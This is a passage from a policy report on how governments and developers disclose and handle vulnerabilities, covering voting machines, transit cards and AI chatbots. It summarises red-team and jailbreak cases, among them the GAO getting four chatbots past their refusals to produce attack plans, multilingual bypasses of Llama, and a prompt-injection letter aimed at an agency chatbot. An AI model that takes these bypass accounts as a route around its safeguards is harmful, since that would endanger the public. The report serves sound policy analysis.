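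Ordinary rules could have screened out this finding. In the same policy that excludes third-party systems, the NCSC asks researchers not to report vulnerabilities that nobody can exploit. This usually saves time, but CAISI's case shows that two seemingly harmless bugs can become dangerous once an attacker can also manipulate the model. An agency that runs an AI agent would benefit from accepting reports of such bugs, even if it gives them low priority.

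The British work took longer. From May 2025, AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping people make biological weapons. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of the safeguards, models without some of the usual restrictions, and the recorded reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the problem, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its rules, or retrained the software that detects dangerous requests. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI attacked the safeguards again after each repair.

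By the end, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Developing an attack that worked on a wide range of requests now took sophisticated techniques and would set off many warnings that could get the attacker's account banned. These changes made a successful attack less likely but did not rule it out. Anthropic had a similar experience with the same institutes. According to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, one jailbreak was so severe that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them.

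| | What OpenAI published | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's attack | Its consequences, its general type, its approximate success rate and the time to fix it | The method, the number of attempts and the exact dates |
| AISI's reports | Their approximate number, the kinds of repair and AISI's overall opinion | The jailbreaks, the severity of each report and how well each repair worked |

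Publishing the consequences without the method was sensible, and the post came out within about two months of CAISI's July tests. But OpenAI, whose product had the flaws, also wrote the account of them. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but refers readers to the companies for the findings, as CAISI did. The press had few other sources and got at least one detail wrong. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's engineers first believed the vulnerabilities were harmless, while OpenAI says CAISI's team believed this. OpenAI's post also doesn't mention whether anyone warned companies that make similar agents. A benefits agency that had bought one of those agents would have needed that warning more than OpenAI's account.

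### Reporting to several owners at once

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to make such warnings easier. They first compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Between June and August 2025, they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Some of these experts were security researchers who tested early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had already found.

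Only 3 of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Nine allowed public disclosure, and 8 coordinated with other organisations. These counts describe what each system offers and may overstate what developers do in practice, because Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish reports or share them with competitors. The counts also depend on which of a developer's channels is examined. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a channel among the nine that allowed public disclosure, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that both companies' jailbreak programmes forbid disclosure without consent.

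Of the 12, CISA's form is the most relevant to government systems. It required 18 to 20 answers and offered neither anonymity nor public disclosure. It may not be typical, since it is for security incidents and CISA has other forms. Still, a caseworker who noticed that letters were altering summaries would have good reason to want anonymity if she feared losing her job for reporting it.

FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Because possessing the evidence can itself be a crime, anyone who answers yes to the last question gets directions to the proper authorities instead of the usual form. Everyone else must answer at least six questions and can answer up to 30. The site then produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software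 can read. The reporter can keep it or send it to several recipients at once, and the site suggests recipients based on the product in the report.

CERT/CC is one of the recipients. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts and the university's AI security response team review the reports and, where necessary, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and integrators. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notes. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis there and advised the project, said that someone who finds a flaw in one product usually doesn't check whether other vendors and integrators have it too. She thinks many AI flaws have probably gone unreported for lack of a formal structure.

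Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and most of the organisations they consulted were in North America and Europe. Sending one report to many recipients also makes an unfixed vulnerability more likely to leak. The site reduces one part of this risk by not storing reports, but it can't control what recipients do with them. The benefits agency may not be on the list of recipients, so the person who found the letter problem might still have to contact it separately.

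### British advice on safeguard bypasses

AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, a 2025 post written jointly with the NCSC, discusses how to handle reports of safeguard bypasses, which are ways around the protections that stop a model from helping with something harmful. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two organisations broadly welcomed programmes that invite the public to find bypasses. They recommended a clearly defined scope, an internal review that deals with initial weaknesses before launch, and reports that are easy to track and reproduce.

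They also warned that sorting and managing the reports can cost a lot, and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. Professional Security adds that organisations need sound security management first, or they might mishandle the reports. The advice draws partly on AISI's experience of judging a public competition to attack AI agents. An agency that takes months to answer ordinary security reports should probably fix that before it invites thousands of people to try jailbreaks on its chatbot.

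The NCSC and AISI left open how to handle attacks that work on more than one model, how public the programmes should be, and how to judge severity without knowing where people use the model. The severity question is especially important for governments. A developer might reasonably give the letter attack a low rating if most customers use the model to summarise meeting notes, but at the benefits agency the same attack could lead to fraudulent payments. The agency should therefore make its own assessment and send it to the developer, which otherwise can't know how much the flaw matters there.

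### Do AI-specific channels duplicate working ones?

Some experts would rather extend the existing system than build another. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, recommends applying established disclosure policies to AI, partly because so many organisations that adopt AI don't know about its vulnerabilities. *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, proposes adding new standards for AI vulnerabilities to trusted frameworks such as the CVE programme. Longpre and colleagues found that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to send a report, and a separate system with its own form could easily add to the confusion.

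The objection holds for the lookup tool. CERT/CC, CISA and the agency's own disclosure policy can all handle a missing permission check, and a special AI channel would only delay the repair. The objection also mostly holds for prompt injection that causes a security breach, since 71% of the policies that addressed AI already accept such reports.

The argument about duplicating existing channels is much weaker for jailbreaks and false answers, because often no working channel exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave have an interest in better treatment for people who do such work, but the exclusions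 are in the companies' own policies.

One proposed solution is an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports, rate their severity, warn every affected developer and set a limited embargo. Researchers could appeal to it when a developer ignores them. But CERT/CC already has much of the necessary infrastructure, and a second organisation would have to earn the same trust. Connecting a wider reporting form to the existing coordinators, as FLARE-AI does, seems the better first step.

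Governments also have an easier remedy. An agency can accept reports about anything its chatbot does, including false answers and faults in the model, and take responsibility for passing them to the integrator and the developer. The person who found the letter would then have to contact only the agency.

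## How have earlier audits of public systems published live vulnerabilities?

After an agency learns of an attack, someone has to decide what to tell the public while the attack still works. Researchers who examined voting machines and transit cards faced this decision long before agencies bought chatbots. One state published most of its findings within days, while in another case a federal judge kept a report secret for nearly two years.

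### California's voting machines, 2007

In 2007 Debra Bowen, California's new Secretary of State, ordered a review of the state's electronic voting systems and paid the University of California to do it. Counties could use only systems her office had certified, so she had considerable leverage over the manufacturers. Government Technology's *California Unveils Details On Top to Bottom Review* describes a plan for three teams of about seven people each to study the systems' documents and source code.

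The teams examined products from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. A fourth company, ES&S, gave access so late that Bowen postponed its evaluation, according to ABC News' *California Report Slams E-Voting System Security*.

Separate red teams attacked the machines and compromised all three systems. *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) explains that the teams made no assumptions about the seals, guards and procedures that might stop an attacker on election day. Critics called the tests unrealistic, which was a reasonable complaint about the red-team results alone, but the reviewers also had evidence from the source code. Matt Blaze (2007), one of the code reviewers, wrote that the red teams had succeeded because the machines' built-in security didn't work properly, and that protecting the machines in a real election would probably be very hard.

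The review began on May 31, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF (2007). California published the red-team reports in late July and the source code reports on August 2. Blaze believed these reports were the most detailed public account of how the systems worked and what could go wrong with them. The teams put the steps an attacker would need in *restricted annexes*, parts of an audit report that only named readers may see, and told public readers that they had withheld material. The official list of reports in the California Secretary of State's *Top-to-Bottom Review* includes a statement by David Wagner, who led the code review, on how the teams protected sensitive information.

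State law gave Bowen until August 3 to decide which machines counties could use in the following February's presidential primary. Shortly before midnight, she withdrew approval from nearly every system and then restored it with conditions, according to *Paper Ballots For California!*, a post by Friedman, a blogger who campaigned against electronic voting. Most polling places could keep only one Diebold or Sequoia touch-screen machine, mainly for disabled voters, and officials had to count all of its paper records by hand. These conditions greatly reduced the number of votes that depended on the software, though its weaknesses remained.

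The state published the reports from its review of the systems' documents later than the rest. They still weren't out on September 11, and the state's press office couldn't say when they would be, according to Gideon (2007), in *Only Three-Quarters Of the Review Reports Have Been Released*. The official list now includes them.

The fixed date that made publication quick also limited the research. In *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, Schneier quotes Bishop's complaint that the study's major problem was time. The teams may therefore have missed vulnerabilities that a longer review would have caught.

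### Two transit cards, 2008

Nobody commissioned the next two pieces of research, and in both the researchers ended up in court.

Three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied Boston's subway fare system for a class. Without inside access, they worked with tickets and cards that anyone could buy. They planned to present their results at the DEF CON hacker conference that August, leaving out some details that a fare dodger would need. They met the transit authority's police less than a week before the talk, which left far too little time to repair the fare system.

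The authority sued two days before the talk, and a federal judge temporarily barred the students from giving it. By then the organisers had given conference attendees the slides. The authority also attached the students' confidential report, which contained more detail than the slides, to its public court filing. It asked the court to keep the students quiet for five months. Ten days after the first order, another judge refused, because the computer-crime law the authority relied on probably didn't cover giving a talk. The two sides later settled, and the students agreed to help the authority improve its system.

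The Dutch researchers, a group at Radboud University in Nijmegen, gave much more notice. They had worked out the secret encryption in the Mifare Classic, a chip that the Netherlands was building into its new national transit card. Many Dutch government buildings used the chip in their entry passes, and Boston used it too. In March 2008 the researchers warned the government and NXP, the chip's maker. They told the public that they could copy cards but withheld the method until a scientific conference in October.

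NXP asked a court in Arnhem to block publication of the paper. The court refused in July, partly because of the researchers' freedom of expression and partly because it thought any damage would come mainly from the chip's weakness. The paper appeared in October with the full method, about seven months after the warning. Software companies usually get 45 or 90 days between a warning and publication.

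Seven months was enough time to post more guards at government buildings but far too little to replace a national fare system, and the Dutch transit companies went ahead with the card. In early 2011 a journalist showed that people could manipulate the cards with cheap equipment and software from the internet, then travel on them. The companies began issuing cards with a different chip later that year. The paper made fraud easier, but other researchers had already begun to reverse-engineer the same chip, so banning the paper would probably only have delayed the fraud.

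### Swiss Post's public test, 2019

The Swiss government and the cantons required Swiss Post to let the public attack a new version of its internet voting system before any canton used it. The test ran for four weeks from February 25, 2019. More than 3,000 people signed up, and the largest reward, for changing votes without detection, was 50,000 Swiss francs.

Earlier that month, Swiss Post had also released the source code, written by the Spanish company Scytl. Readers had to register and accept limits on when they could publish a vulnerability, but copies soon reached people who had not agreed to those limits.

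The attackers submitted 173 reports, of which the organisers accepted 16, all minor. People who read the code found the serious flaws. The system shuffled the encrypted votes so that nobody could link a vote to a voter, and produced a mathematical proof that no vote had changed in the process. The researchers Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague found that whoever ran the shuffle could change votes and still produce a proof that passed the check. They published this on March 12, about five weeks after the code came out and while the public test was still running.

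Swiss Post replied that an attacker would have needed control of Swiss Post's protected computers. That was true, but the proof was meant to ensure that voters wouldn't have to trust whoever controlled those computers. Swiss Post also admitted that the error had been known since 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it.

No Swiss canton was using the new version, but the Australian state of New South Wales also used Scytl software, and its citizens were already voting online in a state election. The state's electoral commission confirmed that its system had the same flaw and promised a patch, adding that the affected computer was not connected to the internet. Publishing a vulnerability in one government's system may therefore disclose a live one in another's. The letter could likewise disclose live vulnerabilities in other agencies' chatbots.

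Later in March the same researchers reported an error in the part of the system that lets voters check that their votes arrived correctly. This error affected the older version, which four cantons were using. Swiss Post withdrew the system before the vote in May. It later bought the rights to the software, published a reworked version and set up a permanent reward program for reporting flaws. Three cantons began using the reworked version in 2023.

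### Georgia's ballot-marking devices, 2021 to 2023

The Georgia case began with a lawsuit. According to 11Alive, an Atlanta television station, the plaintiffs wanted the state to replace its touch-screen devices, which print a ballot for the voter, with hand-marked paper ballots. Judge Amy Totenberg allowed their expert, J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan, to test one of the devices, Dominion's ImageCast X. He and Drew Springall of Auburn University had a machine and its software but not the source code. In a news story archived by News Sniffer, Halderman called their work the first comprehensive independent study of a widely used American voting machine in over ten years.

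They filed a 96-page report in July 2021. Totenberg sealed it because she feared that somebody might use it to hack an election, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. She let CISA see it in early 2022. In a public advisory that June, CISA described nine vulnerabilities in general terms, recommended protective measures and said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the vulnerabilities in an election. Election officials in other states that had bought the same device therefore waited about 11 months for a warning.

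Dominion's lawyers then hired MITRE to assess the report. MITRE's *Independent Technical Review* (2022) judged the attacks operationally infeasible, assuming that officials strictly controlled access to the equipment. Georgia's officials had similarly argued that Halderman found the vulnerabilities only because the court gave him unusual access, and that the state's procedures would stop a real attacker.

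Evidence from Coffee County, in the south of the state, badly weakens that argument. Kevin Skoglund (2022), an expert for the plaintiffs, stated in a court declaration that complete copies of the county's election software and data went to at least ten people from at least seven organisations between January and June 2021. The county's election director had also given two visitors more than 13 hours with the system. This was all before Halderman filed his report, so sealing it could not recover the software, though it did keep his methods from anyone who had a copy.

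Totenberg released both reports on June 14, 2023, after supporters and critics of the machines had asked her to. She redacted the most sensitive passages of Halderman's. In the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Update to MITRE Report* (2023), Brad Raffensperger said the MITRE document proved that "voting machines do not flip votes". That claim is too broad for MITRE's report to support, because MITRE had assessed how practical certain attacks would be. Halderman had shown that the attacks were possible, but not that anyone had carried them out.

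Dominion had new software ready by then, but Georgia decided not to install it until after the 2024 presidential election because updating every machine would take too long. The public therefore read about live vulnerabilities more than a year before that election, although keeping them secret for nearly two years had not led to a fix either.

### The GAO's test of four chatbots, 2026

In spring 2026 the GAO attacked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies that make them. All four are commercial products, and the GAO tested no government systems. Kevin Walsh, who directs its audits of computer systems and security, described the work as something of a departure from its usual reviews of government, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The exercise is still relevant because a public auditor had to decide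 how much to publish about weaknesses that the companies might not have fixed.

Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the GAO to find out how people could misuse such products. The investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about an explosive device meant to kill many people and two to an attack on the electrical grid. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a blog post by a company founder who read the report, gives more detail on the method. The investigators opened ordinary accounts and posed as people who knew little about AI. They started with prewritten prompts from NIST, MITRE and academic studies, which failed on all four chatbots. They then wrote new requests based on each chatbot's replies. They had agreed to give up on a chatbot after 24 working hours without usable information.

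According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated October 16 and released on November 18, the safeguards on all four chatbots responded by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got around them with common techniques, and each chatbot produced usable attack information in under 12 hours. If the investigators had used only the prewritten prompts, all four chatbots would have had good results.

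One company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the conversations, but the auditors couldn't tell whether a safeguard or an error was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

#### How good were the plans?

The GAO checked the answers through research, site visits and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. It called the plans largely viable, meaning a person could probably carry them out. It left some steps untested for safety reasons and did not claim that an attack would succeed.

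The plans had mistakes, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a date when the expected event was not taking place, according to IBTimes UK. Walsh told Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that the two explosives plans contained no invented information. That seems too strong, because the wrong date probably came from one of them. Both gave exact dates, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), and FedScoop reports that only two of the four plans did.

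The GAO also said that AI had done in hours what could have taken weeks or months, although much of the information was already on the internet. The GAO had no comparison group to support its claim about speed. Anthropic asked whether the chatbots offered any advantage over ordinary searching. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the work. The claim is plausible, but the test shows only that people could get the information from the chatbots.

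#### What the GAO withheld

The public version of the GAO's report has 61 pages, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). It includes the scenarios, the chatbots' reactions, summaries of the plans and the companies' letters. The GAO withheld its prompts, the instructions for the attacks and some details of the plans, and identified the chatbots only as A to D.

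Press accounts differ on whether the GAO disclosed its techniques. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the GAO withheld its methods of bypassing the safeguards, while Homeland Security News Wire lists several types of jailbreak from the GAO's report, such as role-playing. The GAO most likely named broad types that were already well known and withheld the wording of its prompts, in which case the public loses very little.

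Hiding the names is harder to judge. It stops attackers from learning which product helped with which crime, and it prevents a misleading ranking. But it also keeps customers from knowing which result applies to the product they use, and lets each company talk about the industry's problem instead of its own.

Walsh told Cybernews that there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the work, and that staying silent would have been like "putting your head in the sand". The GAO waited several months after the tests to publish. By then, all four companies said they had improved their products. The GAO had not repeated its attacks to check, so readers can't tell which vulnerabilities were still live.

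#### The companies' replies

Anthropic accepted that a determined tester could obtain harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify the findings. In a letter quoted by Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, the company asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. That is a reasonable request from the company that has to retrain the model, and a much smaller one than a demand to publish the prompts. It is unclear how much the GAO eventually shared.

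OpenAI evidently saw more, because it reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to the investigators. According to Brinsa, OpenAI counted only three, about 0.9%, that fell short of its current policies. Even if that count of individual answers is accurate, the investigators ended up with information they could use. OpenAI also objected that the GAO had not clearly separated what ChatGPT supplied from what the investigators added. This is a fair question, because MeriTalk reports that the investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. The GAO referred OpenAI to its description of the method and maintained that ChatGPT had provided information that could be used in an attack.

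OpenAI then sent the same requests to its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer answers. Nobody independent has checked this. OpenAI also reused the requests unchanged, while the investigators in the original test adapted theirs to the model's answers.

Google said the GAO had tested earlier models and that the company kept improving them. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it had improved every layer of its technology, including training and moderation.

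#### One test per chatbot

The GAO agreed with Anthropic that its tests captured a single moment, were too few for statistical significance and could not support comparisons. A single test can succeed even if only 5% of such attempts on a chatbot work, so one success gives almost no information about how often the next investigator would succeed. The four results together give a little more information, because if attempts succeeded at the same rate on all four chatbots, that rate would have to be at least 47% for four successes in a row to have even a 5% chance of happening. But the chatbots got different scenarios, so there is no strong reason to assume that the rates were the same.

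These limits don't weaken the main finding, because one success is enough to show that an ordinary customer could get past a product's safeguards.

Hassan, who is due to lead the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, has promised that one of its first hearings will be about AI.

### Comparing the six cases

| Case | Who commissioned it | Testers' access | What stayed secret | Time to publication | Who decided | What followed |
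|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Secretary of State | Machines, documents and source code | Steps for carrying out the attacks | About two months from the start of the review | Secretary of State | Strict limits on the machines by August 3 |
| Boston | Nobody | Tickets and cards on public sale | Some details, until the authority's own court filing | A court blocked the talk, but the slides were already out | Students, then federal judges | A settlement and cooperation |
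| Netherlands | Nobody | Chips on public sale | The method, for about seven months | Warning in March, full paper in October | Researchers, after a court refused a ban | Extra guards within months, new chips in 2011 |
| Swiss Post | Federal government and cantons | Test system and source code | Little | About five weeks from the code's release to the first serious flaw | Researchers | Withdrawal of the system, then a reworked version |
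| Georgia | Plaintiffs, with a court's permission | A machine and its software | The whole report at first, sensitive passages later | 11 months to the advisory, nearly two years to the report | Federal judge | No software update before the 2024 election |
| GAO | A senator | Ordinary customer accounts | Prompts, attack details and which chatbot gave which result | Several months after the tests | GAO | Senate hearings planned |

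The best argument for partial publication is that officials can warn the public and recommend protection without printing instructions for an attack, as they did in California and Georgia. California's voters could read why Bowen had restricted the machines, and CISA used a short advisory to tell election officials what to do, a year before Halderman's report came out. A general warning about the letter attack would also give a legislature enough information to demand a second income check.

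But partial publication did not guarantee a repair. Bowen acted within days because she had a legal deadline and could refuse to certify a machine. Totenberg's court had no comparable deadline for Georgia to install new software, and Georgia didn't install it. Their different results may have had more to do with those powers than with how many pages each released.

Leaving out details also makes disputes harder to settle. For almost a year after MITRE finished its review, the public could read neither Halderman's evidence nor MITRE's reply to it. Anthropic likewise could not confirm the GAO's results from the information it had received. In both cases, a neutral expert with the full evidence could have told everyone else whether the published summary was fair. A restricted annex would be a good way to give an expert that evidence.

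Total secrecy also protected these systems less than its defenders hoped. Copies of Georgia's software were circulating before the court had a report to seal, and Boston's transit authority published the document it was trying to suppress. The Dutch case supports more caution, because people eventually used the weakness to travel without paying. Three years passed between the warning and the new chips, and the full method was public for most of that time.

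These cases don't prove that partial publication is the best policy, because they are famous only because something went wrong or somebody sued. An agency that received a secret report and quietly repaired its system would not appear in the table, even if secrecy had worked perfectly. Attacks can also go undetected. Fare fraud with copied cards may eventually show up in the accounts, but votes altered through the Swiss flaw would have passed the check.

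Nobody can know what would have happened if California had kept its 2007 reports sealed. Voting machines also differ from chatbots because they are kept in locked rooms between elections, while strangers can question a chatbot all day.

As far as the public record shows, criminals or fare dodgers exploited the published weakness in only one of the six cases, the Dutch card. Six cases would be too few to show whether publication tends to lead to attacks, even if they had been picked at random. If publication led to attacks half the time, a random sample of six would still include one or none about 11% of the time. Answering the question would require a list of all the serious vulnerabilities auditors have found in public systems, including unpublished ones, and the agencies that keep such findings secret have little reason to supply it.

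## When do governments withhold findings, and do their reasons hold?

Suppose a journalist asks the benefits agency for its report on the letter with hidden instructions, and the agency refuses. It might say that attackers would copy the letter, that claimants would learn to game the agency's checks, that the report affects national security, or that it contains the developer's trade secrets. The real reason, which no agency would put in a refusal, might be that the report makes the agency or its minister look bad.

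Outsiders can rarely prove why an agency withheld a report, and agencies often have mixed motives, because a report can be both dangerous to publish and embarrassing. Outsiders can more easily check whether the agency is withholding more than its stated reason covers.

### Testing the four reasons

The case for keeping a flaw from attackers is strongest when it is live, hard to find and easy to exploit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026), a US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive networks within hours. A list of them could save a foreign intelligence service months of work. But this reason lasts only until the flaws are fixed, so it matters when the secrecy will end and what the agency is doing in the meantime. The benefits agency is probably protecting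 claimants if it has switched off uploads and expects a repair in 60 days, but if it has no plan to repair anything, the secrecy mainly protects the agency itself.

*Gaming* requires no break-in and no skill. A dishonest claimant who hears about the empty box on the claim form can leave it empty. Retraining the model may not solve the problem, because the new model will probably have shortcuts of its own. A finding can be gamed if claimants could easily change the detail it reveals and still commit the fraud, as they could with the empty box but not with their age.

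*National security* can justify secrecy about what the government can detect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the classified benchmark for new AI models but accepts that classification keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't catch. That is a good reason to keep a report from the public but not from every overseer, so the justification holds only if someone independent has read the material, such as a judge or a congressional committee with the right clearance.

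Finally, a developer may have spent years on safeguards that a rival could copy from a detailed audit report. If auditors publish such *trade secrets*, developers may also stop giving them voluntary access. This reason holds only if the withheld fact would help a competitor build the product. The design of a filter might, but the rate at which the chatbot invents savings limits would help a competitor only with sales.

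All four reasons can also be checked against what the agency has published before. If an agency announces one year that its chatbot resisted 99% of attacks, then says the next year's figure is too sensitive to publish, the second figure was probably worse.

### The unpublished CAMLIS report

In October 2024, testers attacked AI products from four companies at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security in Arlington, Virginia. The companies had applied to take part. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* is the organisers' account of the exercise. Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that also ran the Pentagon's medical test, invited the 30 best performers from NIST's ARIA crowd test and split them into two teams. The teams used a special testing interface to try to make the products misbehave in six categories of risk. They also judged whether NIST's AI 600-1, which lists the risks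 of generative AI and suggests ways to reduce them, was useful for this kind of work.

The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, a summary of a *WIRED* investigation, identifies the products as Meta's language model Llama, the AI modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator and a security system from Robust Intelligence. The testers, about 40 by this account, found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards. Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other products disclosed personal data or gave guidance on cyberattacks. Like the Pentagon's 800 findings, the 139 mean little without the number of attempts and the severity of each result. None of the four products was a government system, but an agency could use any of them.

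The testers' report never came out. People familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that officials had held it back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. In *unofficial publication* (2025), a note on a Williams College website, a participant confirms that the report went unpublished and notes the timing, January 2025. The participant gives no direct evidence of the reason and tells readers to "draw your own conclusions".

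Officials might instead have worried about helping attackers, since the report described attacks on named products that may have still worked, or about upsetting the companies, which had volunteered. A former NIST employee also told *WIRED* that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. NIST published its report on the ARIA pilot, by Amironesei and colleagues, in 2025, so officials evidently didn't object to all work of this kind. But ARIA's testers worked on television spoilers and meal plans, while the CAMLIS testers worked on subjects such as disinformation. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation and diversity from NIST's framework, although it also called for exercises much like the CAMLIS one.

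The political explanation still seems the most likely, although it relies on anonymous sources. Concern about attackers would justify removing the methods, and concern about the companies would justify removing their names. Neither would justify withholding the testers' criticism, which nobody could exploit, that some of NIST's risk categories were too vague to use. If the sources are right, officials in the outgoing administration may have shelved the report before anyone in the new one asked them to.

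The organisers published their account a year after the exercise. They give no count of the findings and call the co-organiser "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", although the acknowledgments thank colleagues at NIST.

### SyRI and the gaming argument

The Dutch government stated its reason openly. Its fraud-detection system, SyRI, linked records from tax offices, benefit agencies and municipalities to select people for investigation. The law allowed 17 categories of data. According to the government's evidence, as summarized by The Hague District Court (2020), each *risk indicator* that applied to a person earned points, with more points for rarer indicators. Anyone whose total reached a threshold became a potential suspect. After a human check, the ministry could issue a *risk report*, which officials could keep for two years without telling the person.

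The Dutch social affairs ministry decided in 2017 to keep the risk models of SyRI, a fraud detection system, secret, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*. In 2018 the political party D66 drafted a motion calling for SyRI's algorithms to be published or, if that was impossible, for a technical audit. Tamara van Ark, the responsible state secretary, advised the party against filing it and warned that offenders could adapt their behaviour. That is a reasonable objection to publication, but auditors could have examined the models without publishing them.

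A coalition of civil society groups and two individuals sued the Dutch government over SyRI. The government told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing records. It would not show the judges the model or its indicators, arguing that citizens could then adjust their conduct. The judges said they could not verify the government's description, check how the ministry had validated the indicators, or tell whether the model was biased against people with low incomes or immigrant backgrounds. By then the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. In February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants.

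The judges in the SyRI case accepted that welfare fraud was costly and that the state had a pressing need to fight it. They objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" the lack of other legal safeguards to make up for it. A secret model might therefore have been lawful if somebody independent had examined it thoroughly. The Dutch data protection authority could monitor SyRI only in a general way, after the fact, and the judges considered that insufficient. Human Rights Watch (2020) described the ruling more broadly, writing that the court was not persuaded that the authorities had to hide how the model worked.

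The court's own examples show that the gaming argument is stronger for some indicators than for others. Parliament had already learned that SyRI might look for two benefit recipients who registered at different addresses but lived together. If a couple reads this and corrects their registration, publication has ended their fraud. In a project that predated SyRI, officials in 65 municipalities compared people's water use with where they said they lived. A fraudster who learned about that check could run the taps in an empty flat. But as AlgorithmWatch points out, low water use can also mean that someone collects rainwater, lives frugally or has a broken meter.

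Indicators that are only loosely connected to fraud are the easiest to game, and they are also more likely to flag honest people. The indicators with the strongest case for secrecy are therefore often the ones that most need an outside check. Agencies can also make gaming less profitable without secrecy by choosing some cases at random, because a fraudster who knows every indicator can still get caught.

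### The British welfare department's refusals

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first benefit payment. It has refused to release details of its fraud models, arguing that this would help fraudsters.

In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported on an internal fairness analysis that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained through a freedom of information request. The department's analysts had found statistically significant differences in how the model treated people by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The released version did not show which ages or nationalities did worse. The department had not yet checked for bias by race, sex or religion. It replied that a member of staff always made the final decision. That is some reassurance,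 but a wrongly selected claimant may still have to wait for money.

The risk of gaming gives the department a better reason to withhold the groups for advances than for most benefits. People cannot change their age to avoid an investigation, but criminals apply for advances with stolen identities, and a gang that knew which ages and nationalities the model rarely flagged could choose its victims accordingly. This would justify keeping the most detailed figures from the public, but not from the National Audit Office, which has a legal right to see them and could publish an opinion on whether the differences were acceptable.

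British law similarly allows a public body to withhold information whose release would be likely to hinder crime prevention, but only if the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it.

### What the law allows

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal agencies' records, subject to nine exemptions. Five are particularly relevant to test results.

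| Exemption | What an agency may withhold | Closest reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | National security |
| 3 | Information that another statute protects | Depends on the statute |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information | Trade secrets |
| 5 | Internal deliberations, legal advice and presidential communications | None of the four: it protects frank advice |
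| 7(E) | Law enforcement techniques and guidelines | Gaming |

No exemption covers embarrassment, and President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to prevent embarrassment. This rule is hard to enforce because judges seldom overrule the government on what would harm national security. In a September 2025 case over intelligence records, the court decided that Exemptions 1 and 3 depended on a single question, whether disclosure would improperly reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods (Justice Department, 2025). An agency can win such a case without showing that it had a good reason to withhold the records.

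No FOIA exemption specifically covers a live vulnerability in an unclassified system. Agencies once relied on a broad reading of Exemption 2 to withhold material that could help people get around the rules, but the Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). They now need another exemption to withhold such material. That can be difficult for a benefits chatbot, because Exemption 7(E) applies only to records compiled for law enforcement.

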